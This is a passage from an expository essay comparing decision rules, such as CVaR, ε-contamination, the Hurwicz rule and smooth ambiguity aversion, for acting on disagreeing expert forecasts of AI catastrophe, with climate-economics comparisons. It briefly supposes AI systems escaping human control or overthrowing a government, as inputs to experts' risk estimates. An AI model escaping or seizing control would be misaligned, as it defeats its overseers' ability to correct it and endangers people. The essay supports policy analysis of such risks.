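The same sensitivity gives experts an incentive to exaggerate. If the expert on the panel of ten who believes the probability is 20% claims 100% because they want stronger regulation, the plain average rises by eight points. The expert-reweighted estimate at α = 20% rises from 52.5% to 85%, and the highest forecast rises from 70% to 100%. The exaggeration therefore has a slightly larger effect under expert reweighting (32.5 points) than under the highest-forecast rule (30 points). On the panel of 100, one such expert would raise the result by 3.25 points under expert reweighting and still by 30 under the highest-forecast rule.

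Exaggerating downwards has no effect. An expert who believes the probability is 5% gets no weight under either rule, so claiming zero instead changes nothing. A government that publishes its rule in advance should therefore expect the strategic errors in the forecasts it receives to be mostly upwards.

People can also coordinate. At α = 20%, two members of the panel of ten can raise the effective probability to 100% by both claiming 100%. On a panel of 100 it would take 20 people, whereas under the highest-forecast rule one person is enough on either panel. In general, a faction needs a share α of the reference weight to dictate the result, which is a practical reason to avoid a very small α, regardless of anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

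Sceptics can respond by inviting more sceptics. After the newcomer has raised the expert-reweighting estimate for the panel of ten to 80%, they would need to add 11 members who say 0.1% to bring it back below 52.5%. The highest-forecast rule has the advantage that extra sceptics can't lower its result, because it depends on which views exist and not on how many people an organiser found to repeat each one.

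### How the result depends on the size of the panel

The highest forecast tends to rise with the number of people asked, even if opinion stays the same. If 1% of a population hold an extreme view, a randomly chosen panel of ten has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of including at least one of them. For a panel of 100 the chance is 63%, and for 1,000 it is almost 100%. Two agencies could draw their experts from the same field, apply the same rule and act on very different probabilities because one had a bigger budget for consultation.

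To see how much this matters without adding more extreme forecasts, suppose a large population in which a tenth of the people give each of the panel's ten forecasts. The table shows the average result for panels drawn at random from that population.

| Size of random panel | Highest forecast, on average | Expert reweighting at α = 20%, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 46.4% |
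| 100 | 70% | 51.3% |
| Whole population | 70% | 52.5% |

Expert reweighting has this problem too, since small panels understate the figure for the population. But as the panel grows, its result approaches the average forecast of the most pessimistic fifth of the population, which would be 55.5% if 1% of the population held the 99% view. With a large enough panel, the highest forecast would be 99%, the most extreme view anyone holds, even if only one person in 10,000 held it.

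The AI Impacts survey included answers of 100%. A government that applied the highest-forecast rule to all the survey's respondents would have to treat catastrophe as certain unless it acted, a view that nearly every respondent rejects. To avoid this, it would have to exclude the respondents who answered 100%.

### Who counts as credible

The highest-forecast rule therefore depends on a sharp line between credible and non-credible forecasts. An official who is almost undecided about whether the expert's 70% forecast is credible still has to choose between an effective probability of 70% and one of 35%.

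Expert reweighting lets an official who is unsure about a forecast discount it partially, instead of having to either accept or exclude it. If the expert at 70% has a weight of 10%, like everyone else, the result at α = 20% is 52.5%. If the official halves that weight and shares the rest equally among the other nine experts, the result is 40.4%, and at a weight of zero it is 28.3%. A small change in the weight has a small effect on the result. But the official has to choose a weight for every expert and a tail share, and any of these numbers may be hard to justify.

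Conditional value-at-risk still leaves some line between experts who count and those who don't. It caps each expert's weight at a multiple of their reference weight, so an expert with a reference weight of zero stays at zero, as does everyone left off the panel. Alon and Gayer also consider a society that refuses to rule out any member's belief. This removes the line among members, but if such a society judges options by the worst case, its most pessimistic member determines the result.

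Regulators faced this problem over earthquakes. The US Department of Energy's guidelines for estimating the shaking that its facilities should withstand used a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study that combined several experts' judgements. According to a reviewer's comment on DOE-STD-1024-92, an earlier draft left out "expert #5", and a later one put the expert back in. The reviewer objected that the results with this expert were outliers, and that including them raised the design figure by about 25–40%. The guidelines discussed numerous studies that justified the exclusion. The disputed figure was an average, so the other experts' estimates diluted the outlier. If the guidelines had adopted the highest estimate instead, the decision to include or exclude one expert could have determined the whole figure.

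The same study shows another danger of adopting the highest estimate. Its hazard estimates for nuclear plants in the eastern United States were far higher than those of a rival study by the Electric Power Research Institute. According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, researchers at Livermore traced the gap to how the experts' judgements had been collected. Once they accounted for this, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors. An agency that had adopted the higher estimates because they were higher would have been responding mostly to a difference in method.

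People disagree about which AI forecasts are credible as sharply as they disagree about the probabilities. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that when worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", and that they called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to comply with many of those actions, but he takes the risks seriously and credits many others with thinking about them soberly. A government that adopted his view of who is credible would include some very worried experts and exclude others. He gives no test that an official could use to distinguish them, and the test can't be how alarming a forecast is, because the rule would then exclude the very forecasts it is meant to include.

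### Evidence about who is right

Under the rule of adopting the most pessimistic credible forecast, evidence against the expert who made that forecast has no effect until somebody excludes it. Suppose three test results are each twice as likely on the views of the other nine experts as on the view of the expert at 70%. If the government revises its weights by Bayes' rule, this expert's weight falls from 10% to 1.4%, and the conditional value-at-risk at α = 20% falls from 52.5% to 31.6%. The highest forecast is still 70%. At some point the government will decide that the expert is no longer credible, and the effective probability under the rule will then drop to 35% in one step. The last result triggers the entire change, although it was no stronger as evidence than the first two.

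The highest-forecast rule also ignores evidence in favour of the pessimists. If tests kept supporting the expert who forecasts 70%, the rule would still give 70%, whereas the figure from expert reweighting at α = 20% would rise from 52.5% to 70% as that expert's weight grew from 10% to 20%.

This advantage disappears when α is very small. At α = 1%, the same expert would still receive all the weight after the three unfavourable results, so the government would act on 70%, as it would under the highest-forecast rule. Experts may also revise their own forecasts, as some of the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration did when they lowered theirs. Either rule would respond to such a revision if it affected the highest forecasts.

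### The best case for the highest forecast

Despite these problems, there are serious arguments for the rule, mainly that nobody can defend a set of weights. *How to Decide When Experts Disagree* (Woodward and Bishop, 1997) argues that when a panel's beliefs diverge widely, policymakers may face "pure uncertainty", in which they have no probabilities to work with. The paper draws on a 1972 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that rational rules for such choices depend on the extremes of what might happen, not on the midpoint.

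Woodward and Bishop applied this approach to global warming, using the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. Athanassoglou and Bosetti describe the set-up as a choice between two stylised experts, one expecting moderate damage and the other catastrophic damage. Woodward and Bishop concluded that a rational government would maximise its worst-case payoff by following the emissions path that was best if the catastrophic expert was right. The chance of learning the true damage later strengthened the case for early action.

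Experience with AI forecasts supports the premise about weights, since neither track records nor discounts for shared sources have settled what the weights should be. Even for earthquakes, where there is far more data, the National Research Council suggested that combining experts by judgement might be at least as valid as using a formula. A yes-or-no decision about credibility is also easier to defend in public, because officials can hold a hearing on whether critics have refuted an argument, while it is hard to imagine one on whether it deserves a weight of 7% or 12%.

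However, the extremes in Arrow and Hurwicz's result include the best case as well as the worst, so a government that adopted the panel's lowest forecast, 0.1%, would also be relying on an extreme. Having no weights for the forecasts is a reason to ignore the middle of the range, but choosing the pessimistic end requires a further argument.

An obvious argument for adopting the most pessimistic credible forecast is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can lift AI restrictions that prove unnecessary. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, warning of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

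Yet a government can take irreversibility into account without any pessimistic adjustment. The measure that costs 12 and halves the risk isn't worth taking at the panel's plain average of 14.65%. But suppose a delay would let the government find out which of the ten experts was right before it decided. It would then adopt the measure only if the true figure was 35% or 70%, for a net saving of 5.5 or 23. Each expert has a one in ten chance of being right, so the delay has an expected value of (5.5 + 23)/10 = 2.85. A government acting on the average forecast would therefore pay for the delay. Irreversibility is a good reason to do that, but not to set the probability of catastrophe at 70%.

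Another argument is that a well-argued minority may be right, and any method that uses weights lets the majority outweigh it. A government would struggle to dismiss Paul Christiano, for example. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published on 16 November, introduces him as the inventor of a standard method for training AI systems on human feedback and a former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, on the current trajectory, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Other prominent researchers share his level of concern. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported in September that leading figures had backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction.

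But the highest-forecast rule is a crude way to protect such a minority, because it ignores how well each credible forecast is argued. If someone with a worse argument and a higher number also passes the credibility test, the government acts on that number and the better-argued forecast has no effect. Expert reweighting at a moderate α would let both forecasts count, and the government could give more weight to an expert whose argument it found much better.

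The rule also requires a probability of catastrophe, which the most important warnings often don't contain. Christiano's one in three is the chance that a sufficiently powerful AI exists, not the chance that it overthrows anyone. He also thinks no current approach has better than even odds, on its own, of keeping such an AI under control. Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake, because developers could combine several approaches, and he hopes AI systems themselves will help find a solution. An official would therefore have to add much of their own judgment to turn the warning into a forecast.

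One can also object to mixing forecasts at all. Athanassoglou and Bosetti credit an anonymous referee with an example in which one expert says the water in a container is freezing and another says it is boiling. If we know that one of them is right, averaging their views seems to imply that the water is tepid, which we know is false. On this argument, a government should consider each expert's view separately, as the highest-forecast rule does.

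The example is less damaging to averaging than it looks. Averaging the two temperatures gives tepid water, but averaging the two probability distributions gives a 50% chance of freezing water and a 50% chance of boiling water, which is what we ought to believe if we trust the experts equally. Someone who believed this would make the right decision about whether to put a hand in. Likewise, a government that adopts a pooled forecast of 14.65% need not believe that AI is moderately dangerous, which no expert believes. It may believe that AI is either very dangerous or almost harmless, without knowing which.

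### Measures that carry their own risks

So far, a safety measure has had a cost but no danger of its own. Many proposals for AI aren't like that. Critics of a national restriction on advanced AI fear that a hostile state would build it first, and that the result could be as bad as an accident. Suppose a government must choose between letting AI development proceed and restricting it, and consults four groups of experts whose members agree among themselves:

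| Group | Reference weight | Expected loss if development proceeds | Expected loss if the government restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, who think AI is safe and useful | 40% | 1 | 12 |
| Moderates | 30% | 10 | 8 |
| Accident pessimists, who expect AI to escape control | 20% | 50 | 25 |
| Rivalry pessimists, who expect a hostile state to take the lead | 10% | 1 | 60 |

It is no longer obvious what "the most pessimistic forecast" means. The rivalry pessimists give the highest number in the table, but it concerns restriction. The accident pessimists are the most pessimistic about AI itself, and theirs is the forecast that people usually have in mind. The rules give these results:

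| Rule | Proceeding | Restricting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss under the reference weights | 13.5 | 18.2 | Proceed |
| Expert reweighting, α = 50% | 26 | 26.8 | Proceed |
| Expert reweighting, α = 20% | 50 | 42.5 | Restrict |
| Each option's own worst case | 50 | 60 | Proceed |
| Forecast of the accident pessimists | 50 | 25 | Restrict |

The last two rows are different rules, although both look like "assume the worst". A government that adopts the accident pessimists' forecast uses it for both options, so it compares 50 with 25. If it instead judges each option by its own worst case, it uses the accident pessimists' forecast for proceeding and the rivalry pessimists' for restricting, so it compares 50 with 60, even though no group believes both figures. Hill's formula for combining experts can also judge the two options by different forecasts, because it chooses the least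 favourable weights separately for each option. So can expert reweighting, which turns into the own-worst-case rule when α is small enough.

The two versions coincided in Woodward and Bishop's example. The experts in it disagreed about how much damage warming would do, so the pessimist expected the worse outcome whatever the government did about emissions. Woodward and Bishop's conclusion doesn't automatically apply to AI, where different people may be the most pessimistic about different policies.

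Comparing the options one tenth of the weight at a time, starting with each option's most pessimistic experts, shows why the choice changes twice as α falls. In the worst tenth, proceeding loses 50 and restricting loses 60, so proceeding is ahead by 10. In the second tenth, proceeding still loses 50, because the accident pessimists have 20% of the weight, but restricting loses only 25, because the rivalry pessimists have just 10%. Restricting is now ahead by 15 in total. In the third tenth, proceeding loses 10 under the moderates' forecast and restricting loses another 25, which exactly cancels restricting's lead. Adding the remaining groups puts proceeding ahead.

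Restricting is therefore the better choice only if α is between 14% and 30%. A government that lowered α from 50% to 20% to be more careful would switch to restricting AI, and would switch back if it lowered α further to 10%. When both options are dangerous, a smaller α means more caution about whichever danger has the most alarming forecast, even if very few people share that forecast, so a small α is not a precaution against AI in particular.

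The choice at α = 20% also depends on the weights. If the rivalry pessimists had a weight of 15% instead of 10%, and the sceptics 35% instead of 40%, restricting would score 51.25 and the government would let development proceed. The choice changes when the rivalry pessimists' weight reaches about 14.3%. Under the own-worst-case rule, their weight makes no difference as long as they are on the panel. If the government follows the accident pessimists' forecast, neither the rivalry pessimists' weight nor their presence on the panel makes a difference.

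Forecasts from real experts can produce the same kind of reversal. Athanassoglou and Bosetti used the forecasts of 14 European specialists to value public research spending on solar energy. With equal weights on the specialists, the expected net benefit was about $1.4 billion for keeping spending at its current level and about $7.8 billion for raising it by half. With the weights least favourable to each option, the first had an expected loss of about $3.7 billion and the second about $5.5 billion, so the order reversed. They recommend examining the results over a range of settings instead of relying on one, and cautiously favour a third option, doubling the spending.

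Neither rule takes the experts' reasons into account. The sceptics and the rivalry pessimists both favour proceeding and expect a loss of 1 from it, but the sceptics are concerned about lost benefits and the rivalry pessimists about a hostile state. Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022) warn in *Disagreement Aversion* that experts can agree on a choice while disagreeing substantially about the reasons for it, and call such agreement spurious. The difference in reasons matters here because the two groups would disagree about a new proposal such as an enforceable treaty restricting every country, which would remove most of the rivalry pessimists' objection but none of the sceptics'.

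A government may also be able to compromise between the two policies. Suppose a partial restriction had losses halfway between those of proceeding and restricting, which would be 6.5, 9, 37.5 and 30.5 for the four groups. Its worst-case loss would be 37.5, lower than that of either original policy, and expert reweighting would favour it at both α = 50% and α = 20%. Someone who adopted the accident pessimists' forecast would still prefer the full restriction, because they would see nothing to hedge against. But the halfway figures are an assumption. If a partial restriction slowed careful developers and left reckless ones alone, its losses could be worse than those of either policy, and the government would have to ask the four groups for separate estimates of them.

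## Other rules between the average and the highest forecast

CVaR is one of several rules that give a number between the pooled forecast and the highest forecast, which are 14.65% and 70% for the panel of ten. The rules differ mainly in how far they let an expert's weight move. Under CVaR, a weight can fall to zero but can't rise above w/α. Other rules set a floor instead of a ceiling, set both, or set neither and penalize large changes in the weights. The panel calculations are again illustrative and give all ten experts equal reference weights.

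### Mixing the average with the highest forecast

The simplest alternative takes a fixed share ε of the highest forecast and the rest from the average:

effective probability = (1 − ε) × p̄ + ε × (highest forecast)

Under the rule statisticians call ε-contamination, a government trusts its reference weights but allows that a share ε of the total weight could belong anywhere on the panel. It assumes the worst and gives that share to the expert with the highest forecast. At ε = 20%, the expert at 70% gets 28% of the weight and each of the others gets 8%, so the combined forecast is 0.8 × 14.65% + 0.2 × 70% = 25.7%.

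*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2026) describes the corresponding set of weights. Each expert's weight must be at least 1 − ε times its reference value, with no set upper limit.

The floor gives every expert some influence. The DNA screening discussed earlier, which only the eight less pessimistic experts thought useful, was worth nothing under CVaR at α = 20% but is worth 1.7 percentage points under ε-contamination at ε = 20%.

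The rule's main weakness is that a single expert always has a weight of at least ε, however many people the government consults. Even on a panel of a thousand, each one-point rise in the highest forecast raises the result by at least a fifth of a point. The dispute over who is credible therefore remains, in a milder form. Excluding the expert at 70% lowers the result from 25.7% to 13.8%, which is below the original average.

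### Mixing the highest forecast with the lowest

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed looking at the best and worst cases and ignoring everything between them. Applied to forecasts, his rule is

effective probability = a × (highest forecast) + (1 − a) × (lowest forecast)

where a is called the pessimism index. At a = 50%, the panel's result is 35.05%, the figure that came up earlier as a counterexample to Hill's theorem.

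The rule needs no reference weights, and a formal argument supports it when nobody has any. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) sets out the conditions behind Arrow and Hurwicz's result that only the extremes should matter. One condition is that deleting a duplicate possibility shouldn't change the choice. The plain average violates it. In Denœux's example, an investor picks the share with the highest average return over three economic scenarios. Splitting the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, changes which share has the highest average, even though life on Mars doesn't affect the returns.

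For a panel, the condition means that adding a second expert with the same views as the first does not change the result, which is reasonable only if the second expert is repeating the first.

The Hurwicz rule can also be less cautious than the average. If nine experts say 40% and one says 10%, the average is 37%, but the rule gives 25% at a = 50%. The rule can penalise hedging too. Suppose three equally trusted experts are each certain of a catastrophe with a loss of 100, but by different routes. One programme would block only the second expert's route, another would block only the third's, and neither would help if the first expert is right. Dividing the budget between them would halve the loss from the second and third routes. At a = 50%, the rule ranks this below funding either programme alone, because the highest possible loss is still 100 while the lowest rises from 0 to 50.

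| Programme | Expected loss according to each expert | Plain average | Hurwicz rule, a = 50% | CVaR, α = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the second route | 100, 0, 100 | 66.7 | 50 | 100 |
| Block the third route | 100, 100, 0 | 66.7 | 50 | 100 |
| Divide the budget | 100, 50, 50 | 66.7 | 75 | 83.3 |

The Hurwicz rule ranks dividing the budget last because it removes the best case without changing the worst case. A government that wanted protection against misjudging the experts would want the opposite ranking.

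Denœux describes a repair by the computer scientist Ronald Yager, who sets the overall degree of optimism and then spreads the weights over all the ranks as evenly as that degree allows. When optimism and pessimism balance, the result is the plain average. On the panel, that is 14.65%, compared with 35.05% under the Hurwicz rule, so most of the caution in the Hurwicz figure comes from ignoring the eight middle forecasts.

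### Mixing the average with CVaR

A government can keep both the floor and the ceiling by mixing the average with CVaR:

effective probability = (1 − ε) × p̄ + ε × CVaR

With ε = 50% and α = 20%, the panel's result is halfway between 14.65% and 52.5%, or 33.6%. In the set of weights that Gotoh and colleagues give for this rule, expert i's weight can be anything from (1 − ε)wᵢ to (1 − ε)wᵢ + εwᵢ/α, here 5% to 30%. The two most pessimistic experts get 30% each and the other eight get 5% each. The earlier rule that gave 28.8%, which met Wang and Zitikis's axioms on the panel but is not CVaR, is also a mixture of this kind, with ε = 37.5%.

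The parameters are easier to explain as limits on the weights. If no weight may fall below L times its reference value or rise above U times it, the result is

L × p̄ + (1 − L) × CVaR, with a tail share of (1 − L)/(U − L)

The mixture above has L = 0.5 and U = 3. Gotoh and colleagues suggest setting U = 1/L, which leaves only one number to choose. At L = 0.5 and U = 2, the government assumes that its weight for any expert could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, and the panel's result is 26.6%. An official could explain that assumption in one sentence, and critics could debate whether two is the right factor.

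Gotoh and colleagues also show that when a government wants only a little extra caution, and so sets the cap in CVaR barely above 1, the increase over the average depends on how far the lowest outcome is below the average. The worst outcome matters only through its effect on the average. On the panel, CVaR at α = 90% drops the expert at 0.1% and averages the other nine equally, which gives 16.3%. This is an odd way to take the pessimists more seriously, because all nine remaining experts gain the same weight. In the mixture, the increase depends on how far the tail is above the average, even when ε is tiny.

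The mixture's weakness is that its general form has two parameters, and different pairs can give the same effective probability for one policy but lead to different advice about another. The screening programme is worth about one percentage point with ε = 50% and α = 20%, but it would be worth more under a mixture with the same effective probability and a smaller α, because the floor would be higher. The factor-of-two version avoids this problem but is somewhat less flexible.

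### Smooth aversion to ambiguity

All the rules so far have corners, where a tiny change in a forecast can switch weight from one expert to another. In 2005 the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a model without corners. It passes each expert's expected utility through a curved function that makes bad results count for more, then averages the transformed values using the reference weights. The model separates aversion to ambiguity, which the curvature expresses, from beliefs, which the reference weights express.

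If the function is exponential and the catastrophe has a loss of 1, the effective probability is

S = (1/θ) × ln(w₁exp(θp₁) + … + wₙexp(θpₙ))

where θ is the degree of ambiguity aversion. As θ falls towards zero, S approaches the average, and as θ grows, it approaches the highest forecast. At θ = 5, the panel's result is 32.1%.

This formula is also a form of reweighting. Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, note that the exponential case covers the preferences that Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use in their work on economic policies that still perform well if the model is wrong. In that version, any weights λ are allowed, but moving away from the reference weights carries a penalty:

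S = the maximum over all λ of { λ₁p₁ + … + λₙpₙ − (1/θ) × D(λ, w) }

D is the relative entropy, the sum of λᵢ × ln(λᵢ/wᵢ) over the experts. It is zero when the new weights λᵢ equal the original weights wᵢ, and it grows as the two sets of weights become more different.

We can show that the two formulas agree by defining the weights λ*ᵢ = wᵢ × exp(θpᵢ − θS), which add up to 1 because of how S is defined. Taking logarithms gives pᵢ = S + (1/θ) × ln(λ*ᵢ/wᵢ). Substituting this into the quantity in braces gives S − (1/θ) × D(λ, λ*). Relative entropy is never negative, so the maximum is S, reached when λ = λ*.

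At θ = 5, these weights put about 66% on the expert who forecasts 70%, 12% on the expert who forecasts 35% and 2% on the expert who forecasts 0.1%. The average forecast under them is 52.2%, almost the same as CVaR's 52.5% at α = 20%, but this rule then subtracts a penalty of 20.1 points, which CVaR does not.

The penalty makes "effective probability" a less exact term for this rule. A small proportional cut in every forecast is worth as much as it would be if the probability were 52.2% rather than 32.1%. Halving every forecast lowers S by well over half, from 32.1% to 11.1%.

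The rule's most awkward feature is that θ depends on the units of loss. If a catastrophe has a loss of 100 instead of 1, θ must be 0.05 to give the same advice. If the government doubles its estimate of the loss but keeps θ unchanged, the effective probability rises from 32.1% to 47.4%, even though no expert has changed their forecast. This means the probability and the loss can't be discussed separately, although some people might want more caution when more is at stake. The rule therefore fails the scaling condition for a coherent risk measure, which CVaR, ε-contamination and the average–CVaR mixture all meet.

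The exponential rule does have an advantage in the example of the AI project with four scenarios, where CVaR rejected a plan before a test and adopted it afterwards. If each scenario is the view of an expert who is certain of it, the exponential rule ranks the plans the same way at both points. With θ = 0.5 per unit of loss, halting after a worrying result scores 6.65 before the test and 8 afterwards, while continuing scores 7.27 and 8.63. The rule doesn't keep plans consistent in general. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, explain that one way of extending the smooth model over time keeps plans consistent and another doesn't, and the difference matters once the experts' own forecasts contain chance.

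### How the rules compare

Comparing the rules is fairer when they are about equally pessimistic, so the table uses settings that put each result near one third. It also shows what happens when the earlier test of adding a newcomer who forecasts 99% is repeated.

| Rule and setting | Effective probability | Weight on the five lowest forecasts | Rise when the newcomer joins ten experts | Rise when the newcomer joins 100 experts |
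|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 40% | 33.75% | 0% | 18.1 points | 2 points |
| Average and highest, ε = 35% | 34% | 32.5% | 15.1 points | 10.7 points |
| Highest and lowest, a = 50% | 35.05% | 50% | 14.5 points | 14.5 points |
| Average and CVaR, ε = 50%, α = 20% | 33.6% | 25% | 17.6 points | 1.9 points |
| Exponential, θ = 5 | 32.1% | 10.7% | 25 points | 4.8 points |

On the small panel, the hard cap gives little protection, and two of the simpler rules do better. On the large panel, CVaR and the average–CVaR mixture are clearly the hardest for one person to move. The exponential rule falls in between, because the newcomer gets 22% of the weight despite being one of 101 people. The exponential rule is also the most sensitive if experts supply their own losses. In the earlier case of the expert who multiplied the loss a thousandfold, it would raise the panel's result to about 954, compared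 with 535 for CVaR at α = 20%.

So the cap is an advantage, but pure CVaR isn't needed to get it. The mixture also has a cap, and it keeps a quarter of the weight on the five lowest forecasts. The Hurwicz rule keeps 50% on those five, but it gives all of that to the expert at 0.1% and none to the other four.

To see what each parameter commits a government to, suppose one expert is certain of catastrophe, an equally trusted one is certain of safety, and nobody else has a view. Under the Hurwicz rule with the setting in the table, this disagreement is as bad as a known 50% probability of catastrophe, the same as under the plain average. The equivalent probability is 67.5% under ε-contamination, 75% under the average–CVaR mixture and 86% under the exponential rule. Under CVaR it is 100%, both at α = 40% and at every other tail share up to a half.

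Many people would find that last answer too extreme, since it gives the expert who is certain of safety no influence. Raising α to two thirds lowers the answer to 75%, but then the result for the panel of ten is only 21.7%, compared with 33.6% for the mixture with the same answer. The question is probably also the best way to choose θ, since the number alone means little to anybody. An answer of 62% corresponds to a θ of about 1, which gives 17.2% for the panel.

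### Disputed probabilities in climate economics

Climate economists have applied smooth ambiguity aversion to real disagreements among scientists. Millner and colleagues took 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. They gave the distributions equal weights and fed them into DICE, Nordhaus's climate–economy model. They compared doing nothing about emissions with two fixed policies, which limited carbon dioxide to 2 times and 1.5 times its pre-industrial level.

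They measured each policy's benefit as the percentage rise in a constant level of consumption that would be equally good. With DICE's usual assumptions about damage, ambiguity aversion made little difference. Raising it from zero to 50, which is five times the level they considered representative, increased the benefit of the looser limit from 0.63% to 0.76%. The benefit of the stricter limit rose from about 0.09% to 0.25%, a larger proportional change but still a small amount.

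The result depended heavily on the assumed damage from extreme warming. DICE's usual formula puts the damage from 5°C of warming at 6.5% of the world's output, which Millner and colleagues thought might be much too low. They also tried a formula from the economist Martin Weitzman, which matches DICE's at 2.5°C but puts the damage at 25% of output at 5°C. With this formula, the policy's benefit was far larger, and the effect of ambiguity aversion was also far larger under most assumptions about risk aversion. Millner and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion could plausibly be a major part of the economic case for cutting emissions, but this depends on the damage at temperatures for which nobody has data.

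Berger and colleagues studied a case closer to AI, a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't and whose probability experts dispute. They used interviews with 12 leading climate scientists, published in 2007, about a collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries heat northwards. Eleven estimated the probability that a collapse would happen or become unavoidable, for different amounts of warming by 2100. Three gave zero for every amount of warming. At 4°C, three others gave at least 40%, and at 6°C two gave 90%.

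Berger and colleagues weighted the scientists equally and assumed that a collapse would permanently cost an extra 20% of output. Adding this possibility to DICE, without any aversion to risk or ambiguity, cut optimal emissions for 2010–2100 from 3,813 to 3,301 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Moderate risk aversion lowered them to 3,045 billion, and adding strong ambiguity aversion lowered them a further 8.1%, to 2,799 billion. The reduction from ambiguity aversion was 1.3% when the assumed loss was 10% of output, and 19.8% when it was 30%.

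The adjustment to the probability itself was mild. In one typical run, with strong ambiguity aversion and low risk aversion, it raised the average of the scientists' probabilities at the best level of warming from 6.2% to an effective 7.2%. By comparison, CVaR at α = 20% multiplies the AI panel's average by 3.6.

Berger and colleagues traced most of the effect to the pattern of disagreement. The scientists nearly agreed that a collapse was unlikely with little warming but disagreed widely about what would happen with a lot, so cutting emissions also reduced the disagreement. When Berger and colleagues replaced the real answers with artificial ones whose spread was the same at every temperature, only very high ambiguity aversion made a noticeable difference. They also proved that, with the exponential function, ambiguity aversion raises the optimal effort if effort reduces the variance of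 the experts' probabilities, and lowers it if effort increases that variance.

### What carries over to AI forecasts

The result about variance applies directly to AI, because it concerns only the experts' probabilities. A measure that halves every forecast on the panel also halves their spread, and it is worth nearly three times as much under the exponential rule at θ = 5 as under the plain average. The DNA screening lowers only the forecasts that were already low, which slightly widens the spread, and it is worth 0.7 points under the exponential rule, compared with 2.1 under the plain average. More aversion to ambiguity therefore doesn't mean more support for every safety measure. To know whether that aversion favors a particular measure, a government needs forecasts under several levels of precaution, like those the climate scientists gave for several levels of warming.

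The climate parameters transfer to AI much less well. In Berger and colleagues' simple model, with their most common assumption about risk aversion, strong ambiguity aversion and a loss of 20% of output, the rule is the exponential one with θ of about 2. This gives an effective probability of 20.4% on the AI panel. But θ depends on the size of the loss, and if a catastrophe destroyed 90% of output, the same attitudes would imply a θ of about 21 and an effective probability of 58.9%. As the loss approaches 100% of output, the utility of the catastrophe falls without limit and the effective probability approaches 70%, the highest forecast. The model was designed for a poorer world and has no sensible setting for extinction, so someone would have to assign extinction a finite loss by judgement before using it.

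Even climate economics has no settled way to choose the degree of ambiguity aversion. Millner and colleagues based theirs on experiments in which people gambled on lotteries with unknown odds, and warn that this is "by no means the last word". Those lotteries are very different from a risk of human extinction. Berger and colleagues accept that the shortage of estimates may limit the practical use of their method. A tail share isn't any better supported by evidence, but a government can at least state it without relying on a utility function.

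Both studies also used equal weights, for lack of a basis for any others. Millner and colleagues find this unsatisfying and say that relying on such weights at all leaves them "a little uneasy". Climate economists are better placed to choose weights than anyone assessing AI, since published estimates of climate sensitivity at least rest on shared physics and temperature records that others can check.

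The experts may also all be wrong. Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2021), in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, treat this danger, which economists call misspecification, separately from doubt about which of several models is right. The rules compared here deal only with doubt about which expert is right, and no setting of them can give the panel of ten an effective probability above 70%. A government that suspects the whole panel of missing something therefore has to change the forecasts.
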